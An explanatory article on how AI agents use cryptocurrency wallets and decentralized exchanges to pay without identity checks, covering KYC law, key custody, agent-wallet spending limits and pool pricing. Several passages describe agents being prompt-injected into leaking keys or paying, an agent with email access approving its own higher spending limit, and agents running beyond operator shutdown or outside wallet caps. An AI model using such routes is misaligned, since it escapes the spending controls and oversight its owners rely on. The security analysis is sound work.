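# Cryptocurrency as a way for software to hold and move money without identity checks

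## Why identity checks stop software, and what a blockchain account does without

A cryptocurrency is digital money that a network of computers records on a shared ledger, the blockchain, with no bank or government in charge. Bitcoin, the first, started in 2009. Ethereum followed in 2015 and let people store and run programs on the ledger. More recently, developers have connected cryptocurrency to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. Some now make payments without a person approving each payment.

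Banks and card companies have trouble serving software because the law requires them to establish who their customers are, both before and while serving them. This is called "know your customer", or KYC. A program has no date of birth or passport, and in law it does not exist apart from the people who run it. A blockchain account requires no proof of identity, only a secret number, which a program can generate for itself in a fraction of a second.

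### What a bank has to find out

Under the current rule, set out in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a US bank must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account. The identification number is a taxpayer number for Americans and can be a passport number for foreigners. The bank must then check these details until it can "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". An individual usually shows an unexpired driver's licence or passport, though the bank may also compare the details with a credit bureau's file or a public database. A company shows its articles of incorporation or a business licence.

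The bank also checks the name against the government's lists of terrorists, and it keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes. If it can't verify the applicant's identity, it needs procedures for when to refuse an account, when to close one it has provisionally opened, and when to report the applicant to the authorities. Credit cards fall under the same rule, except that the bank may get the identifying details from a third party before it extends credit.

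According to the rule's sample notice for banks, identity checks are meant to help the government fight money laundering and the funding of terrorism. Both require moving money, and most money moves through institutions. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, call this a chokepoint. Because people must generally hold ordinary currency through banks, authorities can watch a payment there, halt it, or freeze the account behind it. This is far easier if the account has a real name on it. In FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance Customer Identification*, US regulators remind banks that an identification program does not by itself satisfy their other duties, such as reporting suspicious activity.

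Other countries have similar rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wants every country to forbid anonymous accounts, and *Customer Due Diligence*, a chapter of the EU's 2015 directive on the subject, requires member states to do so. Under the FATF's standard, which its Caribbean counterpart publishes as CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, a bank must do much more than check a name and a document. It must also learn who ultimately owns or controls the customer (the "beneficial owner"), what the account is for, and whether later payments fit what the bank knows. A bank that cannot do this must turn the customer away.

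### Why a program cannot be the customer

The basic obstacle for software agents is the definition of a customer, which issuing them a digital passport would not change. ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet* describes the problem roughly as one of missing paperwork, since an identity check requires a document and a face, and an agent has neither.

FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau for financial crime, defines a bank's customer as a "person" that opens a new account. The FFIEC, the joint council of US bank supervisors, reproduces a definition of "person" that includes human beings, corporations, partnerships, trusts, associations and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". Software is not one of these. Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* explains that US law gives AI systems no legal personality. An AI system can manage assets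 but cannot own them or be sued, and the law attributes its actions to a human being or company.

Under FinCEN's rule, when someone opens an account for an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the customer is the individual who opens the account. The drafters presumably did not have software in mind, but the result would be much the same. If someone opened a bank account for a software agent, that person would be the customer, even if the statements carried the agent's name.

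A company is a legal person, so it can have a bank account, and it can let a program make its payments. But the bank still has to identify the people who own and control the company, so using one does not avoid identity checks.

### Paying from someone else's account

Software can still make payments if an identified person opens an account and lets a program use it, because the bank then has an identified customer. Ordinary finance already provides for this arrangement. Citi's *Agentic Commerce A New Chapter for Instant Payments* points to electronic mandates in India, Hong Kong, Australia and Brazil, which let consumers authorise a third party to charge their account. The consumer sets the amount, frequency and payee, and can revoke the mandate in a banking app. Citi considers this close to a ready-made framework for agents.

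In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab said they would not let outside AI agents act inside customers' accounts, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Schwab was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by such agents to move client money. Wells Fargo chose to permit agents at the customer's own risk. The banks' worries included security, because an agent with the customer's password looks exactly like the customer, and agents moving deposits into accounts that pay more interest. The dispute did not arise because the banks didn't know who their customers were. Wells Fargo's new terms treat every payment an agent initiates as authorised by the customer.

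An identity problem remains even here, and it concerns the software's authority to act for someone. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) expect agents to shift payments from instructions that humans give to decisions that software makes for them. As quoted in Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*, they observe that KYC and multifactor authentication assume a human who explicitly approves a transaction. They want frameworks that verify both the agent and the authority its user delegated to it. TechCentral's *How AI agents could rewrite the rules of South African banking* reports that Chipo Mushwana, a payments executive at Nedbank in South Africa, would ask when an agent was created and who owns it, and the second question leads back to a person.

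A program that pays bills from a customer's bank account may look the same from the outside as one that holds money in no identified person's name. But if the customer's program goes wrong, the bank knows whom to call and can close the account. The bank's rules exist to prevent money from being held in nobody's name, which a blockchain makes possible.

### From a secret number to a payment

A blockchain account begins with a private key. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, this is a random number from about 10^77 possibilities, too many for anyone to find another holder's key by guessing. From the private key *k*, software computes a public key *K* = *k*·*G*. Here *G* is a fixed point, used by everyone on the network, on a mathematical curve, and the dot means adding *G* to itself *k* times by the curve's own rules of addition. Computing *K* from *k* is quick, but no known method lets today's computers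 recover *k* from *K* in any useful time. A hash function, which is also easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, then typically turns the public key into a shorter address that works as an account number.

All of this can happen on a machine with no internet connection. There is no form to send in, and the network has no record of the address until a transaction involves it.

To pay, the holder writes a short message that names the amount, the recipient's address and a fee, then uses the private key to sign it. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits this exact message, but only someone with the private key could have made it. The signed message then goes to the network's nodes, the computers that hold copies of the ledger. They check the signature and confirm that the sender has the money and has not already spent it. Marino and Juels stress that nobody can change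 or reverse a payment once the network has accepted it. The fee rewards those who add new entries to the ledger, though some networks destroy part of it, and it rises when many people want to pay at once.

Set beside the bank's duties, the network's checks are few:

| What a bank must establish | What the nodes check |
|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, address, identification number | Nothing |
| Documents or databases that confirm these | Nothing |
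| Who owns or controls the customer | Nothing |
| What the account is for, and whether payments fit | Nothing |
| Whether the name is on a list of terrorists | Nothing |
| Whether the payment order comes from someone entitled to give it | Whether the signature is valid for the address |
| Whether the account can cover the payment | Whether the funds cover the amount and the fee |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academic and industry researchers, lists people's ability to create accounts and transfer funds "without registration or identification" among cryptocurrency's characteristic features. Such a system is usually called permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the protocol's rules can use it.

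Unlike a bank's identity check, the signature shows only that the sender has the key, not who the sender is. The nodes therefore cannot distinguish a person from a program, or either of them from a thief who has copied the key. No help desk can restore a lost key. A program can create its own account, but the new address is empty and ordinarily cannot send anything until somebody has supplied enough of the network's own currency for the fee.

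### Who holds the key, and what the account can hold

Many cryptocurrency owners have never seen a private key because they use a custodial wallet, in which a company keeps the keys and moves the assets on the customer's instructions. In a self-custodied wallet, which regulators also call "unhosted" or "self-hosted", the user holds the key.

Whether anyone has to perform an identity check depends on who holds the keys, because KYC is a duty of firms. Allen and colleagues note that FinCEN's 2013 guidance separated ordinary "users" of virtual currency from "exchangers" and "administrators", and classed only the latter two as money transmitters. A company that holds keys for customers generally has to identify them. A program that pays from a custodial wallet is therefore using the account of a customer the company knows, just as it would be if it paid from a bank account. Under self-custody,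 there is no intermediary firm with a duty to check identity.

An address can belong to a smart contract instead of a key holder. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that can hold its own assets and moves them according to its code when a user calls one of its functions. In most cases nobody, including its creator, can change it after it is deployed. Software therefore held money well before anyone gave a language model a wallet, although a smart contract can only do what its code provides for.

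AI agents mostly spend stablecoins, tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. An agent that has to pay a ten-dollar bill needs something that will still be worth ten dollars tomorrow, and bitcoin may not be. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, finds that agent activity is concentrated on Ethereum and the networks built on top of it, with the stablecoin USDC as the main medium of exchange. However, using a stablecoin means relying on the company that issues it, which can block tokens at a given address.

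Companies also run on-ramps, which convert ordinary money into crypto assets, and off-ramps, which convert them back. Marino and Juels note that regulation often targets these services and custodial wallets, because authorities can find the firms that run them and give those firms orders.

### A pseudonym is not anonymity

Most cryptocurrency networks, including Bitcoin and Ethereum, are not anonymous, although popular accounts often say they are. An address is a pseudonym, and the ledger publishes every payment made under it, with the amount and the other party's address. A bank does roughly the reverse, since it knows the customer's name and keeps the payments private.

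A pseudonym lasts only until someone connects it to a name. This can happen when the holder sells through an exchange that has their passport on file, and the name is then linked to the address's past and future payments. Marino and Juels argue that until then, tracing a payment to an individual can be very difficult, and an observer may be unable to tell whether a human or an agent sent it. A few networks, such as Zcash, can also hide payment details.

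### The industry's claim

On 9 March 2026 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, wrote on X that AI agents would "very soon" outnumber humans in making transactions. "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet," he continued (quoted in Kennedy, 2026, *When AI agents start making payments*). According to FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026), he reasoned that agents cannot satisfy KYC requirements, while a wallet generated from a private key involves no identity check. He has a commercial interest in the point, since Coinbase had launched a line of wallets for agents a month earlier.

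An agent cannot open a bank account as the customer, but it can pay through banks and cards. An agent with a wallet's private key controls the funds, but does not own them under US law. It therefore has no claim of its own in court if someone takes the money, and courts will look for a person or a company to hold responsible for any harm it does. Wu thinks existing rules can manage this when a company deploys the agent, but considers it unresolved when anonymous developers run the agent on decentralised infrastructure.

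Armstrong's claim about numbers was a forecast. On the day he posted it, Roberts (2026), in *There's a strong case for AI and crypto*, cited Bloomberg's assessment that agents' stablecoin purchases were "barely a blip" beside nearly $7 trillion a year of global e-commerce. According to FinTech Weekly, the protocol beneath Coinbase's agent wallets had by then processed more than 50 million transactions, but that figure doesn't measure their value, and payments between programs can be worth fractions of a cent. In August 2026 Allen and colleagues found that crypto still lacked significant traction in payments. They saw promise for agents because crypto has low fees and doesn't assume that every account has a human owner, but they wanted its advocates to measure the benefit instead of only showing that crypto can work for agents.

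An agent can have an account without giving anyone a name. But the money has to come from somewhere, and it is of little use until the agent can exchange or spend it, often with companies that have their own legal duties. At which points between earning and spending does an agent still face an identity check?

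## How a program holds and sends funds

Suppose an AI agent on a rented server has no account and has to pay a data supplier ten dollars in the stablecoin USDC. On Ethereum, it can create an account and make the payment without any identity check, but it can also lose the money in ways that a bank would prevent.

### One payment from start to finish

The agent's software generates a private key and computes the address from it. Nobody checks this step, so a weak key can go unnoticed. If a faulty random number generator picked the key from a small set of numbers, a thief can find it by trying them all, and the nodes will accept the thief's signature as valid.

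Someone then has to fund the new address. The agent does not have to accept the payment or even be running when it arrives. Circle, the company that issues USDC, has a smart contract on Ethereum that records the USDC balance of each address, and a payment changes two of those balances. To send USDC, the agent ordinarily also needs a little ether, Ethereum's own currency, for the fee.

In MetaMask's *Quickstart*, a setup guide from the maker of a popular crypto wallet, the user funds the agent's address from another wallet or an exchange. Users of Coinbase's equivalent can add USDC through Coinbase's own on-ramp, according to Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet*. An exchange or on-ramp has normally identified its customer, but the money in another wallet may come from another program or from someone whose identity has never been checked.

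Once the money is there, the agent's software writes a transaction that names the USDC contract and the instruction to move ten USDC to the supplier's address. It adds a serial number, which stops anyone from submitting the same signed payment twice, and a network number, which stops anyone from reusing the payment on another chain. It also sets limits on how much computation the agent will pay for and on the price per unit, and the signature covers all of these details.

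The node that receives the message checks the signature, the serial number, and whether the account has enough ether for the largest possible fee. The USDC contract checks the USDC balance later, when it runs. If the agent has too little USDC, the transfer fails and the agent still pays the fee. Nobody checks whether the address belongs to the supplier, whether the supplier has delivered the data, or whether someone tricked the agent into paying.

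Ethereum adds a new block, a batch of transactions, about every twelve seconds. The agent can try to cancel the payment only until a block includes it, by signing a different transaction with the same serial number and a higher fee. A very recent block occasionally drops out of the ledger, so a careful supplier waits before handing over anything valuable. Ethereum treats a block as final after about 15 minutes.

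The fee is the amount of computation, which Ethereum's developers measure in units called gas, multiplied by the price per unit. A USDC transfer uses something like 50,000 units. Assume a price of one gwei (a billionth of an ether) per unit, and $2,500 for one ether:

50,000 × 0.000000001 × $2,500 = $0.125

That is 1.25% of a ten-dollar payment. Both prices are round figures for illustration, and the real ones change constantly. If many people wanted to pay at once and gas rose to 30 gwei, the same transfer would cost $3.75. Base, a network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, is much cheaper because it processes transactions itself and records them on Ethereum in compressed batches. At an assumed 0.01 gwei, the transfer costs about an eighth of a cent, plus a usually small share of the cost of recording the batch. The lower fee matters if the agent buys data one request at a time, because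 a twelve-cent fee makes no sense on a one-cent purchase.

Wallet companies can also remove the agent's need for ether. Circle pays the network fees for its agent wallets, up to a cap. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, when a MetaMask agent wallet has too little ether for a token transfer or a swap, a relay service submits the transaction and takes its fee out of the token. This is convenient, but the payment goes through a company that can refuse to submit it.

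If the agent pays the wrong address, Ethereum has no procedure for recalling the payment, whereas a cardholder could dispute a charge. If someone else controls the address, the agent gets the money back only if that person returns it. If nobody has the key, nobody can move the money. Wallet software can catch many typing errors because the pattern of capital letters in an Ethereum address can serve as a checksum. It cannot catch a correctly typed address that belongs to the wrong person, and a language model may well copy such an address from a web page.

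Irreversible payments benefit the supplier, because the customer can't take the data and then reverse the charge. On the agent's side, the nearest substitute for a bank's protection is a form of insurance. MetaMask offers to cover losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that it has deemed safe, though this doesn't reverse the payment.

### Who can use the key

Whoever can get a transaction signed with the key controls the money. That could be the agent, its operator (the person or company that runs it), or someone who has broken into the server. Developers can set up signing in several ways, which differ most when something goes wrong.

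The simplest method is to keep the private key in the agent's own process. MetaMask's "bring your own wallet" mode comes close. The user supplies a seed phrase, a list of words from which software derives the key, and the wallet program reads it on the user's machine. The agent can then pay without waiting for anyone. But anyone who reads the key can also spend the funds, and language models are prone to leaking secrets. A model may print the key in its output or follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, which is known as prompt injection.

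Encrypting the key helps protect the money from a thief who copies the disk, but not from an attacker who persuades the agent to sign a bad payment, since the agent then uses the key in the normal way. If the machine breaks, the money is out of reach unless someone has a backup of the key, and whoever has that backup can also spend the money. MoonPay's *Agentic Finance 101*, a guide to a wallet that keeps its keys on the user's machine, warns that the company cannot recover them.

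Alternatively, the operator keeps the key and the agent only proposes payments. The operator's server can sign any payment that fits its rules, or a person can approve each one. For maximum security, MoonPay recommends approval by a person, who connects a hardware wallet (a small device that stores the key) and confirms every transaction on it by hand. This works well if the person reads what the screen shows, but it is impractical for an agent that makes a thousand small payments a day.

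The operator can also split the key so that no single party has all of it. In a simple version, two parties each choose a secret number, *k*₁ and *k*₂, and the private key is the sum *k* = *k*₁ + *k*₂, which neither of them ever computes. They can still find the public key, because *k*₁·*G* + *k*₂·*G* = *K*. Multi-party computation then lets them sign together without revealing their numbers to each other. Circle uses a similar two-part key and says that it cannot move funds without the user's involvement. Since a signature needs both parts, the user presumably cannot sign without Circle either. If one part is lost and nobody has a backup, nobody can move the money. Other schemes avoid this by requiring only some of the parts, such as any three of five.

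A smart-contract account stores its spending rules on the blockchain. The owner deploys a contract that holds the money, then gives the agent a key that the contract accepts only for certain payments, such as up to $20 a day to a list of approved addresses. If the agent tries to send $500, the transaction fails even though the signature is valid. The owner has a separate key that can cancel the agent's. Someone who stole the agent's key could send at most $140 in a week, and only to approved addresses. These limits don't depend on any company staying in business. However, a bug in the contract could expose the whole balance, and if the developer leaves out the owner's key, nobody can tighten the limits later.

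The remaining arrangement uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that can hide data even from the machine's owner. In MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025), the agent has an "agent key", which proves that a request comes from it, while a separate account key controls the funds. The TEE generates the account key, encrypts it using the agent key, and stores the encrypted copy in an outside database because the TEE has no permanent storage of its own. To pay, the agent signs a request with the agent key. The TEE checks this signature, decrypts the account key, applies its rules, and returns only a signature for the payment. The rules can limit amounts, recipients and frequency, or require human approval for unusual payments.

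The seal offers limited protection. In the same design, if the rules permit it, the agent's side can also use the agent key to request an export of the account key and then decrypt it. MetaMask concedes that when the agent's process holds a secret that can make the TEE sign, the TEE alone is no more secure than giving the process the wallet's key. MetaMask argues for the TEE because it can enforce rules on an agent, which is more likely than an ordinary user to hallucinate or behave unpredictably. It preferred the TEE to splitting the key because a signature from five separate machines took four to five seconds.

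Allen and colleagues also attach "important provisos" to the claim that such hardware prevents tampering and leaks. A developer can go further and run the whole agent inside a TEE, so that even the operator cannot access the key. This affects whether anyone can shut the agent down.

| Arrangement | Who can spend | Who can stop the spending | If someone deceives the agent | If the machine fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
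| Key in the agent's process | The agent and anyone who reads the key | Whoever can shut down the agent, unless someone has a copy of the key | It can send away the whole balance | The money is stuck without a backup |
| Key with the operator | The operator | The operator | The operator may spot the bad payment | If only the agent's machine fails, the operator still has the key |
| Split key | Enough parties acting together | Any party whose part is indispensable | The other parties may refuse to sign | Access depends on backups or spare parts |
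| Smart-contract account | The agent within its limits, and the owner | The owner | The loss stops at the limits, if the contract has no bug | The owner approves a new key |
| Key in a TEE | Whoever has the agent key, within the TEE's rules | Whoever runs the TEE or controls its rules | The loss stops at the limits, if there are any | The encrypted copy survives, but someone needs the agent key and a working TEE to use it |

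### Limits on the agent wallets of 2026

The wallets that companies now sell for agents mostly combine these arrangements. Coinbase launched its version in February 2026. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes keys sealed in TEEs on Coinbase's infrastructure, with caps on what the agent can spend per session and per transaction. MetaMask also keeps the key in a TEE unless the user supplies their own key. Circle splits the key, and MoonPay leaves it on the user's machine.

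Coinbase, Circle and MetaMask all describe these wallets as non-custodial or say that the user keeps custody, even when some or all of the key is on the company's servers. The label matters legally because the duty to check identity depends on who holds the keys. It is also partly accurate, since a company that can refuse to sign but cannot sign by itself can block transfers but cannot take the money. With a TEE, the user has to trust that the sealed program gives the company no way to sign, or find someone who can check.

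By default, Circle lets an agent wallet move only 100 USDC a month. To change this, the user has to set caps per transaction, day, week and month, and can also restrict the agent to approved addresses. MetaMask's *Trading modes* compares two settings. "Guard Mode" limits how much can leave the wallet in any 24 hours and asks the user to approve any transaction that is above the limit or outside the lists of approved addresses and networks. "Beast Mode" removes the limit and the lists, and asks for approval only when a transaction looks malicious or risky.

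Wallet spending limits can overcount or undercount what an agent spends. Under MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, an agent that swaps 10 USDC for ether and then swaps the ether for another stablecoin has used $20 of its limit, although it never had more than $10 at stake. Undercounting is more serious. On Ethereum, a wallet can give another address an allowance, which is permission to take up to a certain amount of a token later. Circle counts a new allowance in full when the agent grants it, but its checks do not apply to allowances the agent granted before the user set the limits, which the other party can still use. MetaMask does not yet count permissions that the agent grants by signing a message, so it relies on its lists of approved addresses and its threat scans to catch harmful ones.

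A spending limit also protects funds only if the agent can't change it. Circle confirms changes to limits with a one-time code emailed to the user. This safeguard fails if the agent can read the user's email, which is a common task for AI agents. In a May 2026 version of its documentation, Circle told users that an agent with access to their inbox could log in for them and perform every wallet operation. In a later version, Circle warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, because anyone who can read the inbox can log in and change the spending policies.

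Coinbase takes nearly the opposite approach to logging in. In *authenticate-wallet*, a set of instructions for agents, it tells an agent that it can authenticate the wallet itself if it has access to email, and otherwise to ask "your human" for an email address and the code.

MetaMask requires the user's approval before an agent can switch to Beast Mode or raise its outflow limit. Users who signed in through a browser approve through an emailed link, so an agent that can read their inbox might be able to approve its own request. Users who signed in by phone approve in the MetaMask app, on a separate device.

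### Whether a person stands behind the wallet

Judging by the companies' setup instructions, a user can open any of these four wallets without an identity document. Coinbase ties the wallet to an email address and confirms the address with a six-digit code. Circle does much the same, and MetaMask accepts an email address, a Google account or its own phone app. MoonPay adds a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. This comes closest to requiring a human, but anyone can solve the captcha, and MoonPay does not learn who did.

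An email address still gives investigators more information than the network alone. They can ask the email provider who uses it, and the wallet company may have login records. But someone can open an inbox under a false name, and an agent with its own inbox can apparently complete Coinbase's login without a person taking part.

MoonPay requires an identity check for one way of funding its agent's wallet, but someone who already has crypto can use another. When it launched the agent product in February 2026, MoonPay (2026) wrote that the agent could trade "once a user verifies and funds the wallet through MoonPay", which suggests that the person supplying the money is checked once and the agent is then free to act. However, in the same announcement MoonPay lists crypto and transfers from an exchange as other ways to fund the wallet. Its help pages mention KYC only in connection with virtual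 accounts, which receive ordinary money from a bank and turn it into stablecoins.

Users can also fund MoonPay's later shopping wallet, PayBox, from a bank account or with cryptocurrency, according to Fortune's *MoonPay launches universal AI shopping wallet for non-technical Claude and ChatGPT consumers* (2026).

Circle screens every transfer against sanctions controls before submitting it to the blockchain. Coinbase screens transfers against the lists of OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, and also blocks high-risk transactions through "know your transaction" (KYT) checks. These checks do not replace "know your customer" (KYC) identity checks, because they can flag a payment to an address linked to a sanctioned group without the company knowing who controls the paying wallet.

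Coinbase also sells a product for identified customers, Coinbase for Agents, which lets people connect an agent to their own account at the exchange or to a separate portfolio within it. This is like letting a program pay from someone's bank account, but with crypto. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Coinbase introduced controls that let users cap the size of each trade and the total over 24 hours, and stop trading if the portfolio falls by a chosen percentage.

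The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* reports that Coinbase enforces the limits on its own servers and that users change them through an account protected by a password and two-factor authentication. Coinbase says the agent therefore cannot change its own permissions, and that users bear the risk of whatever their agents do.

The standalone wallets mainly bring back a company that can refuse transactions. This helps against theft and payments to sanctioned recipients, but it doesn't establish whose money it is. An agent also doesn't have to use one of these wallets. With free software and its own key, it can send transactions straight to the network, where Circle's monthly cap and Coinbase's screening do not apply.

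## How decentralized exchanges swap assets without an account

An agent that owes its data supplier ten USDC but holds only some other token has to swap that token for USDC. Centralized exchanges such as Coinbase and Binance are companies that hold customers' assets and match buyers with sellers, and they generally have to identify their customers. A decentralized exchange, or DEX, is a set of smart contracts that lets users swap tokens without an account at a company. The best known is Uniswap, which started on Ethereum in 2018.

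### Trading against a formula

On many decentralized exchanges, the user trades with a pool, a smart contract that holds a supply of two tokens, rather than with another buyer or seller as on a stock exchange. People who own both tokens deposit them in the pool and share the fees that traders pay. The contract calculates the price from how much of each token the pool holds.

The classic rule for this is the constant-product market maker. If the pool holds *x* of one token and *y* of the other, a trade must leave the product of the two unchanged, apart from fees:

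*x* · *y* = *k*

Someone who sells an amount Δ*x* of the first token raises the pool's stock to *x* + Δ*x*. To keep the product constant, the pool pays out this much of the second token:

Δ*y* = *y* · Δ*x* / (*x* + Δ*x*)

If the sale is tiny, Δ*x* barely changes the denominator, so the seller gets about *y*/*x* per token, which is the pool's quoted price.

If a pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and $100,000 in a stablecoin, the quoted price is $0.10 and *k*, the product of the two amounts, is 100 billion. At that price, another 1,000,000 tokens would be worth $100,000. But if someone sells them to the pool all at once, the pool will have 2,000,000 tokens and must keep $50,000 for *k* to stay at 100 billion. The seller receives the other $50,000, half of the value at the quoted price.

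A typical fee is 0.3%, which the contract takes from the tokens coming in. Only 997,000 of the seller's tokens then count towards the price:

$100,000 × 997,000 / 1,997,000 ≈ $49,925

The fee therefore costs the seller only about $75. The rest of the shortfall occurs because the sale itself lowers the price. The first token sells for almost 10 cents, each one after it sells for slightly less, and the last sells for about 2.5 cents, which is also the pool's new quoted price.

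Selling in a thousand small batches would bring in exactly the same total, before fees, if nobody else traded in between. Waiting helps only if other people buy the token in the meantime, which puts dollars back into the pool.

Other traders keep the pool's price in line with the rest of the market. If another exchange still pays 10 cents per token after the big sale, a trader can buy tokens from the pool, starting at 2.5 cents, and sell them on that exchange until the two prices meet. Programs make most of these trades, since the gap usually closes within seconds.

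### Why a large holding is worth less than its price suggests

Before fees, the share of the quoted value that a seller actually gets is *x* / (*x* + Δ*x*). It depends on how large the holding is compared with the pool's own stock of the token. For the same example pool, with the 0.3% fee included:

| Tokens sold | Quoted value | What the seller receives | Share of quoted value |
|---|---|---|---|
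| 1,000 | $100 | $99.60 | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $9,066 | 90.7% |
| 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $49,925 | 49.9% |
| 10,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $90,884 | 9.1% |

However many tokens the seller has, the pool cannot pay out more than the $100,000 it holds.

This makes it easy to make a token look far more valuable than it is. Suppose someone issues a billion new tokens and puts a million of them into a pool with $100,000. The quoted price is again 10 cents, so websites that multiply price by supply will value the whole issue at $100 million. Yet the holders of the other 999 million tokens could take out less than $100,000 in total unless new buyers added money.

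Such tokens are common because anyone can create a token and open a pool for it. CryptoPotato's *Pump and Uniswap Dominate 2026 Token Listings* reports that CoinGecko, a crypto market data company, counted more than 23.1 million tokens newly listed on the 11 largest decentralized exchanges in 2026, over 4,900 times the number on the 11 largest centralized exchanges. Many reports of wealth held by AI-associated accounts are also based on quoted prices, including reports about Truth Terminal, a chatbot to which strangers sent newly created tokens.

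A real seller may do better than the table suggests. A popular token trades in several pools and on centralized exchanges, and services called aggregators split a large order among them. Newer versions of Uniswap also let depositors concentrate their money near the current price, so moderate sales move the price less. But a very large sale can use up the money in that range, leaving almost none to buy the rest. Estimating what a holding would sell for requires knowing how much money buyers have put up and at what prices.

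### What a program can and cannot do there

A swap takes little more than the payment in the previous section. The agent first gives the exchange's contract an allowance to take the tokens being sold. It then sends a transaction that specifies the amount to sell, the minimum it will accept in return, and a deadline. If it sells 1,000 tokens to the example pool, it can expect $99.60 and might set a minimum of $99. If the pool would pay less than that when the transaction runs, the swap fails and the agent keeps its tokens but still pays the network fee.

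The contract works at any hour of any day and keeps no customer file. An agent can trade within minutes of someone funding its address, without needing approval for a particular market.

The minimum protects the agent from a terrible price but doesn't guarantee a good one. Orders on Ethereum usually wait in a public queue before they are added to a block. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* describes bots that spot a large order there, buy the token ahead of it and sell once the price has risen. The agent then pays more than it otherwise would, up to the limit it set. In November 2026, the judge in the fraud case, Jessica Clarke, described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment without terms of use.

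The exchange also cannot undo a trade. Anyone can issue a token with the same name and logo as a famous one, and some creators write the token's contract so that buyers can never sell. An agent that buys such a token has no one to complain to, because the pool carried out the swap correctly and the depositors who supplied the other side owe the buyer nothing.

A pool can pay out only tokens that exist on its own blockchain. Even bitcoin trades on Ethereum only as substitute tokens, the largest of which depends on companies that hold the real bitcoin. An agent can swap an obscure token for USDC, but a smart contract cannot put dollars in a bank account. If a landlord or cloud provider requires payment by bank transfer, the agent needs an off-ramp or a person with a bank account.

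### How much trading takes place without accounts

Decentralized exchanges handled 19.9% of combined spot trading volume in September 2026, up from 16% in January, according to CoinGecko figures reported by CryptoPotato. In spot trading, traders exchange the assets themselves, as opposed to futures.

In August 2026, The Block's *DEXs capture record 24% of spot crypto trading as CEX volumes sink* (2026) reported a higher figure for July, a record 24%, up from 17% a year earlier. Despite the headline, this is the ratio of decentralized to centralized volume. Users traded $24 on decentralized exchanges for every $100 on centralized ones, so the decentralized share was 24/124, or about 19%, and the two datasets roughly agree. EconoTimes' *DEXs Accounted for 19.8% of Combined CEX and DEX Spot Volume* (2026) makes the same distinction for September, when users traded $279 billion on decentralized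 exchanges and $1.13 trillion on centralized ones.

The totals are less certain than the shares. The amounts in EconoTimes add up to about $1.4 trillion for September, while CryptoPotato gives $860 billion for CoinGecko's top 20 exchanges that month. CoinGecko warned in an earlier study, covered in Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Trading : DEX to CEX Volume Ratios Set New Highs* (2025), that ratios vary with the number of exchanges a provider includes. CoinGecko's March 2026 report, summarised in Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Trading : DEX Growth Remains Steady as CEXs Retain Trading Lead*, put the decentralized share for January at 13.6%, while its later count put it at 16%. But the March report still shows the share nearly doubling from 6.9% two years earlier.

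The Block attributes much of July's record to falling volume on centralized exchanges, although it also credits better aggregators and faster swaps between blockchains. Decentralized exchanges nonetheless handle large sums. EconoTimes' *Decentralized-Exchange Volume Rises 18.59% to $52.42 Billion* (2026) cites figures from DefiLlama, another data provider, for a week in November 2026. Uniswap accounted for $14.58 billion of that week's total, and exchanges on Coinbase's network, Base, for $8.52 billion.

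Trading volume doesn't show how many people use decentralized exchanges, because a single bot can trade the same money hundreds of times a day. Surveys suggest that use is much less widespread than volume implies. *Experiences with Crypto Assets in the U.S. Population* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a July 2025 survey of 5,550 people by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Of those who had bought or sold crypto in the past year, 17.5% said they had used a decentralized exchange. That is about 1.2% of the US population. Another 39.0% didn't know whether they had, so the true figure could be much higher. The definition of a decentralized exchange was also the hardest of the survey's four knowledge questions for crypto owners.

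These figures don't separate out trading by AI agents, because an agent's address looks like any other. But the volumes show that an agent selling a common token would usually find enough money available to buy it.

### Checks on websites and inside pools

Allen and colleagues remark that many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only". Uniswap has a stronger claim to being decentralized than most, since nobody can switch off its pools. However, most people reach those pools through a website, which a company can control. Uniswap Labs, the company that developed the exchange, runs the main one.

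Since 2022 Uniswap Labs has used data from a blockchain analysis firm to screen the addresses that connect to its site, and has blocked those the data links to sanctions or to crimes such as theft. Like the wallet companies' screening, this is not a KYC check, and it can block people who have done nothing wrong. In August 2022, after the US had sanctioned the service Tornado Cash, someone used it to send small amounts of ether to the addresses of celebrities and crypto executives. The website of Aave, a lending service built on smart contracts, then blocked some of the recipients, even though they hadn't asked for the money.

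A website's owner can also decide which assets to show. In July 2021 Uniswap Labs removed about a hundred tokens from its site, including imitations of company shares, but the pools for them stayed open. In 2024 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined Uniswap Labs $175,000 because Americans could use its site to trade certain leveraged tokens, which the regulator treated as illegal derivatives.

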